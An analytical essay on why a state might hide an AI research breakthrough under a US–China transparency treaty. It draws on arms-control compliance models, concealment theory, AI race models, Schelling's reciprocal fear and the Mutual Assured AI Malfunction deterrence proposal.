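# Incentives to conceal an AI breakthrough under a transparency regime

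## What a transparency regime for advanced AI would promise

A transparency regime for advanced AI is an agreement under which states report on their AI development and let others check the reports. It is meant to keep rivals from surprising one another with a leap in a technology that may decide wars and commercial competition. The model is arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data on their missiles and, after long argument, admitted each other's inspectors. AI doesn't fit this model well, because private companies do much of the development and the same data centre can train a chatbot and then a military system.

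Suppose two rival states have such an agreement and both keep to it. Each tells the other before it starts a large training run, the long computation that produces an AI model from data. A laboratory in one state finishes a run that its government declared in advance and the rival monitored throughout. Over the next few weeks, the staff find that the new system does much of their research for them, and that projects that used to take a year now take about three months. They tell their government. The rival knows that the run took place and roughly how large it was, but doesn't know about the speed-up. Should the government report it?

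If the side with the breakthrough discloses it, its rival gains time to respond and may use it to copy the method. If it stays silent, its lead grows every week. It has arguably broken no rule, since it promised to declare training runs and declared the one that produced the breakthrough.

### Leads and warning time

A breakthrough, in the sense used here, is a sudden gain in AI capability, or in the speed of AI research, large enough to change the balance of power. The laboratory's discovery may or may not be one. Suppose that its research now runs four times as fast and that the rival finds the same trick three months later. In those three months the leader has done twelve months of work at the old pace and the rival has done three. The rival is nine months of work behind, but with the trick in hand it covers that distance in a little over two months. If the rival needs two years to find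 the trick, the leader has done eight years of work to the rival's two, and even at the faster pace the rival would take another year and a half to reach the point where the leader then stood. (This assumes a constant speed-up, which flatters the rival's chances if faster research leads to faster research still.)

A decisive advantage is a lead that rivals could not undo once its holder had used it, for instance to disable their weapons or AI projects. Nobody knows how long a lead in AI would have to be to give that advantage, or whether any lead would be enough. Much of the disagreement about transparency stems from different guesses about this.

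A transparency regime helps only if the warning arrives early enough to act on. That depends on both breakout time, which is the time from the start of a violation until the violator can use the results, and detection probability, which is the chance that someone notices the violation within a stated period. If monitors have a one-in-ten chance each month of noticing a hidden training run, and the run and the work that follows it take a year, the chance of noticing in time is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. If the same work takes three months, the chance drops to about 27 per cent, even though the monitors are just as good. These numbers are only illustrative, but with the same monitoring, a shorter breakout time lowers the chance of a timely warning. A breakthrough that speeds up research can therefore weaken the regime just when rivals most need the warning.

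States will monitor one another with or without an agreement. Unilateral monitoring, done by satellites, intercepts or spies without the rival's help, can find a very large building with its own power supply. It has far more trouble establishing what the computers inside are doing. A rival's declarations and records could supply that information.

### Activity, capability and limits

A regime can require states to report their activity, such as how many advanced chips they have, where those chips are, and which large training runs they plan. It can require them to report capability, meaning what a finished system can do. Or it can limit either one, by capping the size of training runs or banning systems with certain abilities. Proposals often combine these measures, which differ greatly in what they would catch.

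The two states in the scene report only activity, and the government with the new system has complied in full. A duty to report capability would cover the speed-up, since a system that quadruples the pace of research is more capable by any ordinary meaning of the word. But such a report depends on the state's honesty and its willingness to find out what its system can do. An inspector can count chips, but checking how much faster a laboratory works would require the laboratory's records from before and after, and probably access to the system. The state could hold back its best version or avoid running a test whose result it would have to report. Even an honest government would probably not know the size of the gain at first, while its staff were still arguing about whether it was twofold or fourfold.

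Limits require restraint as well as candour, and they face a more basic objection. NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, contends that Washington and Beijing both make a category error by treating AI as a class of weapons that can be counted and capped. On its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and the real contest is industrial, over inputs such as compute (the chips and processing power that train and run AI), chip factories and talent. This seems a fair objection to caps on what AI systems can do. It is much weaker against reporting of activity, because the inputs the institute lists include chips and chip factories, which can be counted.

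### Daley's reference case

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes a fairly concrete activity-reporting agreement. He imagines a treaty between the United States and China under which each must declare in advance any training run that uses more than a specified amount of computation on the chips the treaty covers. The treaty forbids a run above that threshold only if the state has not declared it or monitors cannot follow it, so neither side has to stay below any level of compute or capability.

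National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and other evidence, and request a visit on agreed terms if the evidence suggested a breach. The two governments would agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Daley considers only two states for simplicity, but a real regime would need the cooperation of other countries that host chips and cloud services, since a state could otherwise move a computing run abroad.

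Checking declarations of this kind looks feasible, at least in theory. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe involves fitting data centres with narrow-purpose verification hardware and building a mutually verified data centre for computations that preserve each side's privacy. Daley, however, regards it as conjecture that monitors could get proof of compliance from a hostile state without also learning the secrets around it.

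The treaty provides warning, which Daley concedes is a weaker bargain than a cap on capability. It lets both sides keep developing AI while reducing the harm a surprise would do. It is attractive to both only if each expects AI development to continue, neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from the emergency mobilisation that a surprise could set off would outweigh the gains from concealment.

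The condition about small leads matters most. If a lead can become permanent, the leader wants to avoid warning its rival, while the state that expects to trail would welcome a warning. NIPP describes China's position in much the same way. It says China is behind in the most advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains when everyone else slows down. Nuclear arms control partly addressed this problem because some of its agreements rested on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. Daley doubts that a race ending in a durable monopoly would offer any comparable basis for restraint. Daley claims only that the treaty depends on the conditions, not that they hold.

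These conditions also concern what governments believe, which can change after they sign. Two governments might join while both think that leads in AI are short-lived. The laboratory in the scene then gives one of them reason to think a lead could last, and that government is bound by an agreement it would no longer sign.

### What a breakthrough consists of, and what leaves traces

How much the rival could find out for itself depends on what the breakthrough requires. Compute is conspicuous because a cluster for training the most advanced models contains thousands of specialised chips and needs power, cooling, networking and a supply chain with few suppliers. Daley defends monitoring training compute partly for this reason and partly because a large run can generate evidence before the model is finished, while there is still time to respond. A covert project, meaning AI development that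 a state hides from a regime it has joined, would have to disguise all of this or split it among many smaller sites.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and they store what the model has learned. They leave almost no trace, since a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone. Anyone with the file can copy it and run it elsewhere, though running it for many users or automated researchers again takes chips. Daley therefore insists on monitoring during training, because a regime "provides information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

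An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI better or cheaper to build. It may fit on a page of notes or exist only in a few researchers' heads. It can also make a compute threshold ineffective without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose the treaty sets the threshold at a quantity of computation *C*, and a laboratory finds a method that gets the same result from a fifth of the computation. A run just under *C* now yields a model that would previously have taken almost 5*C*, and the state doesn't have to declare it. The threshold also misses new abilities that developers get from an existing model by letting it compute for longer on each problem, because this involves no training run. Daley accepts both points and describes the treaty as governing a workable warning indicator but not capability itself.

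The speed-up in the scene is hard to see from outside. The chips are at a declared site, a data centre that the state has reported and opened to monitoring, and the rival has a record of the run. The laboratory has changed how it uses the finished model, but to an outside observer the data centre looks about as busy as it did the month before.

### Diplomacy in December 2026

The United States and China have announced no binding agreement to report their AI development to each other or to let each other inspect it. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed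 on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Bessent said the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November that major military action should always involve a human decision (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Public statements do not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The channel would also be poorly suited to reporting a system that works better than expected. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is roughly how Daley would expect a leader to reason.

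The multilateral proposals mostly concern what developers should disclose. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The list includes neither the United States nor China. The signatories promise outside testing where appropriate and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth. Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during the British presidency in 2027. The guardrails listed in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) include human control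 over AI, openness from developers about risks and incidents, and checks by independent experts. Neither text would oblige a government to tell a rival how far its own laboratories have come.

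## When a leading state gains more by hiding than by declaring

Suppose the agreement between the two states did require them to report capability, so that silence about the speed-up would be a violation. The government with the new system would then have to compare what it keeps by complying with what it might win by hiding the system and pressing on. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) makes this comparison for arms control in general. The paper does not discuss AI, but its reasoning carries over to a hidden breakthrough except for one important assumption about speed.

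### The compliance condition

In their model, two states bargain over the same disputed issues, period after period. One of them can try to acquire a new military capability, and the other watches. In each period the watching state either offers a share of what is in dispute or takes some costly action, which could be anything from sanctions or an arms build-up of its own to an invasion. The first state can accept the offer and then secretly invest in arms anyway. The investment succeeds within the period or fails, and after a failure the state has to invest again. At the start of the next period the watching state receives a signal, which may miss a violation but never raises a false alarm. (Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to keep, since even a compliant state might then face punishment.)

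A deal in which the first state refrains from arming can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

Here λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the detection probability, the chance that the rival notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. W is what the future is worth to the violator once it has the new capability, and V is what it is worth to the violator if the deal collapses. The cost of one period's effort is k. The discount factor δ, a number below 1, measures how much a state values the next period relative to this one. S is the surplus, or how much better the two states together do under the deal than after it collapses. It is also the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance before it would prefer no deal.

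The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose. The cheater keeps the reward only if its effort fails and the rival doesn't notice, because a successful effort makes the new capability known.

As an invented example, let δ be 0.9 and let the disputed issues be worth 1 in each period, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If the deal collapses, each side's future is worth 4 and an arms race uses up the remaining 2, so S = 2. Once armed, the violator has a future worth 9, and a period's effort reduces its payoff by 0.05. The condition becomes 1.8[λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ 4.5λ − 0.05.

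| Chance of success in one period (λ) | Lowest detection probability that sustains the deal |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 14% |
| 0.2 | about 34% |
| 0.3 | about 60% |
| 0.4 | about 95% |
| above roughly 0.41 | none is high enough |

In the last row, even perfect monitoring fails to deter concealment. When τ is 1, the monitors catch every failed attempt but can do nothing about a successful one, so the left-hand side stays at 1.8 for any value of λ while the temptation keeps growing.

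The size of the payoff W matters as much as how fast the state can arm. If W were 6, the state in this example would comply without any monitoring, however fast it could arm, because the deal can give it as much as 6 (the 4 it would have after a collapse, plus the whole surplus). A decisive advantage pushes W towards 10. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about nuclear weapons. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating changes the balance more when no warheads are allowed. This arguably favours Daley's treaty, which lets both sides develop AI openly and so leaves them less to gain by doing it in secret, at least until one of them has a breakthrough.

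The table holds the collapse values at 4 for simplicity, whereas Coe and Vaynman derive them in an online appendix from what the rival would do without a deal. If the rival would tolerate the arming, V is the larger of the state's value from conflict and its expected value from investing until it succeeds, (−k + δλW)/(1 − δ(1 − λ)). With the numbers above, the expected value from investing rises from 4.0 when λ is 0.1 to 5.6 when λ is 0.2. The surplus in those rows would also be far smaller than 2, since a deal would save little beyond the cost of the arming. But if conflict is worth 4 to each side, the formula implies that the rival would fight or start an arms race once λ passes about 0.22, and V is 4 again. The first two rows therefore show only how the condition works, while the later rows, where success comes quickly, still hold after the correction.

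Both states in an AI regime would have something to hide, a case the appendix also covers. The same surplus must then give both states enough reason to comply. If the example's numbers apply to each state, the detection probability needed at λ = 0.1 rises from 14 to 38 per cent, and the λ above which no amount of monitoring is enough falls from about 0.41 to about 0.21.

### When success comes before the rival can react

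Coe and Vaynman conclude that the two states can always make a deal if monitoring reveals nothing else of military use, because the monitored state can then open itself up as far as its rival needs. They say this holds even if one state could arm quickly and its rival would respond slowly. With perfect monitoring, they reason, cheating on the deal leads to the same outcome as arming without one, so neither side loses anything militarily by making the deal, and both save the expense of arming. They blame the rarity of arms control on inspections that do reveal other secrets.

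Coe and Vaynman's proof in the appendix also assumes that λ and k are arbitrarily small, which makes the temptation arbitrarily small while the threatened loss stays above a fixed amount. They justify this by treating each period as short, so that the rival can react before much arming has happened. This is reasonable for warships or missile factories, but it means that "always" covers only states that cannot make much progress between one observation and the next.

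A state can gain by cheating even if the rival detects every attempt. In the example, let λ be 0.5. From the next period on, a state that complies can expect at most 0.9 × 6, or 5.4. A state that cheats can expect −0.05 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4), or 5.8. Without a deal, the rival would have started the arms race at once and left the cheating state with 4. The deal delays the race by one period, which is long enough to make cheating the better choice.

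λ measures the speed of the hidden work relative to the speed of the rival's response. A sudden breakthrough speeds up the hidden work but not the response. For example, a state's covert project might have a one-in-ten chance of success in each period. If its researchers can now do four periods' work in one, that chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, and the detection probability needed to deter the state rises from 14 to 74 per cent. If the initial chance was one in five, it rises to 59 per cent, and no detection probability is high enough to deter the state.

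Hiding a breakthrough also costs almost nothing, because a government only has to keep quiet about a laboratory result. A state that builds a secret weapons complex has to pay for it, and that cost, k, is the only term on the right-hand side that discourages cheating. In the example, the difference is small because k was already small. Setting k to zero raises the detection probability needed at λ = 0.1 from 14 to 17 per cent.

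A deal might still survive a breakthrough. In the model, success means a capability that changes how the state would fare in a conflict, and a laboratory that works four times as fast doesn't yet have one. Someone must still turn the research into weapons or cyber operations, which may take factories, tests and trained people. If that takes many periods, λ could stay low even after a large jump in research speed. The condition can't be used to estimate how long the conversion takes.

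Coe and Vaynman also assume that success becomes known at once, because a newly armed state wants its rival to know. This fits AI badly, since a state with a breakthrough may prefer to wait while its lead grows. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examine how such waiting affects mutual restraint. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible.

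Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm's internal capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment. A longer lag makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. This holds even though hidden capabilities earn nothing during the lag, which should make secret racing less attractive. If safety research moves at half of full speed and the lag is six months, a firm that races in secret while its rival keeps to the slower pace is three months of full-speed work ahead when the rival finds out. The paper models firms but suggests that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

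*Racing to Ruin* (2026) supports the same view of delay with a model in which each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a lag. The extra lead a firm gains by holding out is at most roughly proportional to the average lag. Fast monitoring therefore reduces what a firm can gain by continuing to race to a small amount, and limits how far the race can run past the point where each firm would choose to stop.

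### What a secret advantage cannot buy

A state can't use a capability to deter a rival or win concessions if nobody knows about it. Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, build on this point to explain why states in a long peacetime rivalry sometimes reveal what they could have hidden. They focus on clandestine capabilities, which work only while the enemy is unaware of them. A state that reveals one risks the rival finding a countermeasure, but if the state hides it, the rival will keep bargaining as though it didn't exist.

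The standard example of a capability worth declaring comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but does not tell the Americans. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out that disclosure would not have made this machine less effective, but would weaken many real capabilities. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret because it feared the Soviet navy would make them quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets made their submarines quieter, and the United States needed years to recover some of the lost ability.

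Green and Long expect a state to reveal a capability that it could duplicate or replace and that the rival may be unable to counter. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, a US programme called CANOPY WING was designed to interfere with Soviet military command systems. The weaknesses it exploited were fairly easy to fix and the capability was hard to replace, so concealment was the obvious choice. Washington had less reason to hide the intercepts it released in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. They exposed Soviet lies about the incident, and the method of listening was hardly unique. Changing the communications would have been expensive for the Soviet Union, and its air defence forces were likely to resist an overhaul.

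By these tests, a leading state does better to hide an algorithmic insight. A rival can counter it by finding or stealing the same idea, possibly within months, and the leader may have nothing comparable in reserve. Even a demonstration can help the rival by showing that the advance is possible and worth looking for. The reply by Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) in *Correspondence* is also about technological diffusion. A lead based on compute passes the tests more easily, because the rival probably knows about the chips already and that knowledge doesn't help it make more.

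A state can sometimes show what a capability does while hiding how it works. The United States appears to have done this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that stealth was real while feeding it false technical information. As of 1988, the CIA had found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) suggests a similar approach for weapons in general, in which a state discloses just enough to convince the audiences that matter and withholds the technical data. A government with a new AI system could let its rival set difficult research problems and hand back the solutions. That would be far more convincing than an announcement and wouldn't reveal the method. But the stealth campaign relied on deception, which would be hard to reconcile with a duty to report truthfully.

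Secrecy also has practical drawbacks. Holmes observes that people tend to get poor results from a weapon they have never practised with under realistic conditions. Green and Long describe classified war games in which most participants aren't cleared to know what the secret capabilities are, so these appear as what one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust". A government that hides an AI research speed-up by restricting the system to a few dozen trusted people will presumably get less research out of it than one that lets every laboratory in the country use it.

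These reasons matter less to a leader that expects to win outright. Green and Long write about long competitions in which neither side expects to do so, and a concession this year is worth having. A government that expects to dictate terms next year has little use for one, because no concession a rival would willingly make comes close to W in the compliance condition. Such a government might still reveal the system eventually, but only once the rival could do nothing about it, which is too late for the disclosure to serve as a warning. In theory, states can also gain from concealment without a decisive prize. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a 2008 model by Meirowitz and Sartori in which states keep their military strength private to get better terms, even though this makes war more likely.

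The leader might be more willing to disclose a breakthrough if it got something specific in return. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the trailing side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but it can reduce the danger only in some cases, and high rewards for coming first limit when the two sides can avoid a race.

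### Keeping a rival on the wrong path

Hiding a breakthrough can also make a rival waste time. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study two firms competing to develop a product such as a vaccine. Each can work on the product with an old technology or first search for a new one that would make development much faster. A firm that finds the new technology can patent it and sell its rival a licence, or keep it secret. The first firm to finish the product takes the whole prize.

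A firm that knows its rival has the new technology may do best to stop searching for it and switch to the old method, since the rival will probably finish soon. A firm that doesn't know keeps searching for something its rival already has. Suppose, for illustration, that the old method takes ten years on average, finding the new technology takes seven and a half, and finishing with the new technology takes one more year. Once the leader has the new technology, a rival that learns of it and switches to the old method has about a 9 per cent chance of finishing first. A rival that doesn't know and keeps searching has about a 6 per cent chance. The leader is very likely to win either way, but by hiding its breakthrough it cuts the rival's chance by about a third.

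However, a leader that hides its breakthrough gives up the licence fee. Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal a discovery when the prize is large enough and the law gives strong enough protection to a firm that made the discovery independently and kept it secret. With that protection, a rival's later patent is unlikely to stop the firm from using its own discovery. When protection is weak or the prize is middling, firms can do better by patenting and sharing, which speeds up innovation.

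States are close to the extreme case. No patent office can forbid a government to use a technique it discovered and kept secret, and a rival government is unlikely to pay a licence fee for one. The prize for a decisive advantage is also about as large as a prize can be. The model therefore gives a fairly strong reason to expect concealment, though its firms risk losing only a market. It also suggests that a regime seeking disclosure would have to offer some payment in place of the licence fee.

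### Whether knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

Whatever the leader wants, some of the earliest formal work on AI races suggests that disclosure may not leave everybody better off. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a safety level. More safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI then either works or causes a disaster, and disaster is less likely the higher the winner's safety level. All teams have the same enmity, the paper's term for how much a team minds another team's success. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

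Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability ranges from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability ranges from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

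In both rows, risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, and it would bear the extra risk either way. If teams know only their own capability, they take large risks when it is low, so the winner is reckless only if every team has low capability. If they can also see each other's capability, they take large risks when the top two are close, which can happen at any level of capability. At full enmity the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is 0.1 ahead accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Openness can still be safer than private knowledge when teams mind losing less and cutting corners does more to help them win, as in the second row.

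Real races involve more luck than this model allows. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the set-up for two states but let the weaker one sometimes win. They add a parameter, decisiveness, for how strongly a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. They find that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives the leader about a 65 per cent chance of winning. Openness helps when the states learn that they are far apart, because then neither gains much by cutting corners, but it does harm when they learn that they are close.

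A transparency regime could therefore publish the two sides' positions just when that information is most likely to make them reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with a stage of research at which the remaining steps are clear, and a state on the edge of a breakthrough may well be at that stage. An earlier finding on AI moratoria, reported in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), also suggests that uncertainty can help: a moratorium is stable in more cases when states are less sure who is ahead.

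The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer are mixed. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of missiles it didn't have, and the US Air Force privately believed the United States was far behind. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. Accurate information would probably have slowed that race. In the space race, accurate information had the opposite effect. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and the first American satellite followed within four months. South Africa hid its small nuclear arsenal until it dismantled the programme in 1990–91, and its secrecy set off no race. These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because each has other plausible explanations and none shows much about how carefully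 engineers worked, which is the model's subject.

Neither model is enough to judge transparency agreements, because each side chooses its level of care only once before the race ends. Nobody can promise restraint, watch whether the other side keeps its promise, and speed up again if it doesn't. Firms can do this in the continuous race that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, and there hidden capability makes restraint harder. Knowing a rival's position seems to be dangerous mainly when the two sides can respond only by adjusting their own speed. An agreement is supposed to give them another way to respond, although the compliance condition shows that a fast enough breakthrough can remove that option.

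The one-shot models imply that a large lead is worth announcing and a small one is not. A rival that learns it is hopelessly behind has no reason to cut corners, so the leader can be careful and still win. On that basis, a fourfold speed-up in research might be worth declaring. But the trailing state in these models can only speed up or take more care, whereas a real rival could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. A government would have to consider that before announcing a large lead.

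## How fear of attack encourages secrecy

A preventive attack is the use of sabotage or force to stop a rival state from gaining an advantage. If the government in the scene reports its fourfold speed-up, it gives the other side a reason to attack and tells it that little time is left to do so. Even a government with no wish to dominate anyone would have to worry about this, so it might hide a breakthrough out of fear.

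### Schelling's reciprocal fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, gave the classic account of how such fears grow. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly. But each may shoot because he expects the other to shoot, and each knows the other is thinking the same way. Schelling asked whether two rational players could end up attacking like this when neither had enough reason to attack at the start.

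An invented example shows how they could. Neither of two governments can tell how nervous the other is. Each believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is an aggressor and will attack whatever happens. Each also sees a 15 per cent chance that the other is very nervous and will strike first if it puts the risk of being struck at 10 per cent or more, and a 10 per cent chance that it is fairly nervous and will strike first at a risk of 25 per cent or more. Otherwise, the other is calm and will strike first only at a risk of 30 per cent or more.

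Aggressors alone create a 10 per cent risk of attack, which is enough to make a very nervous government strike. Every government can work this out, so the risk rises to 25 per cent. That is enough to make a fairly nervous government strike, which raises the risk to 35 per cent, and at that level even a calm government strikes. War is then certain, even though each government had a 90 per cent chance of preferring peace. If the chance of an aggressor were 9 per cent, the process would never start.

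In nuclear deterrence, each side can keep enough weapons safe to retaliate, so neither gains much by striking first. The race to advanced AI may be less stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the loser could not credibly threaten to retaliate.

A state with an AI breakthrough has reason to conceal it even if it isn't planning an attack. Its rival fears what it might do in a year's time, so the state fears that the rival might attack before then and says nothing. Because the rival can foresee this, it has less reason to be reassured when it hears nothing.

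Suppose there is a 6 per cent chance that a state has had a breakthrough in the past year. If the state would declare nine breakthroughs out of ten, a year without a declaration leaves about a 0.6 per cent chance that it is hiding one. If fear of attack means that it would declare only one in five, that chance is about 5 per cent, close to the 6 per cent a rival would have assumed without an agreement.

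Foreign spies could reduce the fear of attack. The online post *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* reproduces a passage in which Schelling cites the physicist Leo Szilard's suggestion that a state might want to give foreign spies immunity, since only they could persuade its enemy that it was not preparing a surprise attack. This works for a state with nothing to hide, but after a breakthrough the same spies would confirm the enemy's fears.

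### Why hidden armament can lead to war

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that a large and rapid shift in power is not enough to cause a preventive war, though scholars often treat it as sufficient. They point out that most such shifts come from a state's own decision to arm, which a rival can threaten to punish. If the rival can see the decision perfectly, the threat keeps the peace. A state gains nothing by starting a weapons programme if its rival will see it and attack before the weapons are ready, so it doesn't start, and the rival has no reason to attack.

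Peace becomes harder to keep when a rival might fail to detect a state's weapons programme. If the rival never attacked without proof, the state would be tempted to arm secretly and reveal the weapons when it was too late to stop it. But if the state is likely to be arming secretly, the rival has reason to attack without proof. Neither side can then count on the other's restraint. Some states arm without being attacked, and some rivals attack states that weren't arming, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

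This is a strong argument for a transparency regime, since it implies that visibility prevents wars as well as surprises. However, peace depends on the state foreseeing the threat of attack and deciding not to arm. The government in the scene made no such decision, because it learned of the speed-up only after the training run. By then, full visibility would show the rival a capability that already exists. The threat of attack can still influence what the government does next, including whether it reports the result.

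### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for using such threats to keep the peace is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Under this form of deterrence, rivals respond to any state's bid for sole dominance in AI by sabotaging its project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation afterwards. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that describes MAIM, presents it partly as a prediction of how states will behave by default.

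A state would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on these steps in advance, so that a small act of sabotage isn't mistaken for the start of a general war. They also want data centres built away from cities, and they see the threat of sabotage as leverage for demanding inspections.

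Hendrycks has suggested that one possible red line, a point at which rivals would act, is thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. The laboratory in the scene hasn't reached it, since people still run the research. But if the laboratory truthfully reported that the system now does much of the work, the rival would learn that the line is close.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that the rival could find this out for itself. First, states would mostly watch chips, compute and data centres, although better algorithms may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025, surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Second, progress may come in bursts too quick for monitors to follow. Third, work on advanced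 models is spread across at least a dozen American laboratories, some of which work at several sites. Fourth, close observation requires espionage, which could also help a rival steal the technology and could itself cause a crisis.

Arnold adds that a state threatened with sabotage would have a rational reason to spread false information and appear further behind than it is. If so, MAIM would encourage deception as well as silence. The rival might then miss a real breakthrough, or wrongly treat chips stockpiled for a national cloud service as evidence of one.

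Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but blame the race to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task). They argue that states would spy on and sabotage each other even without MAIM, which at least adds communication, verification and agreed steps. They also say that in most projections, getting from automated research to superintelligence takes months or years, which would leave rivals time to act.

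This seems a reasonable argument for preferring MAIM to an unmanaged race. It is a weaker argument for a transparency regime, which needs the state with the breakthrough to disclose it. "Months" may also be too short, since the monitors in the earlier example would probably miss a violation that took only three months.

To deter a rival, a threat also needs a red line that both sides recognise. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence and finds that its main weakness is its red lines. AI is likely to speed up research gradually, so a state could move towards the line in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. A foreign government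 would have to judge both the pace of research and the models' abilities from a distance.

MIRI also argues that the plan to use sabotage as leverage for inspections is circular. To carry out the threat, the rival has to know when a state has crossed the line, but it needs the inspections to know that. The rival could instead threaten other assets until the state let inspectors in. That would amount to blackmail, which states have good reason to resist, and inspections gained that way would need careful checking.

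Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But the victim of such an attack would know at once that the power was out, even if it had to work out who was responsible, while a rival may have no idea that a laboratory has started working four times as fast.

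### Deterring the breakthrough or its disclosure

It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. MIRI notes that developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to an earlier copy if an attack damages the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them.

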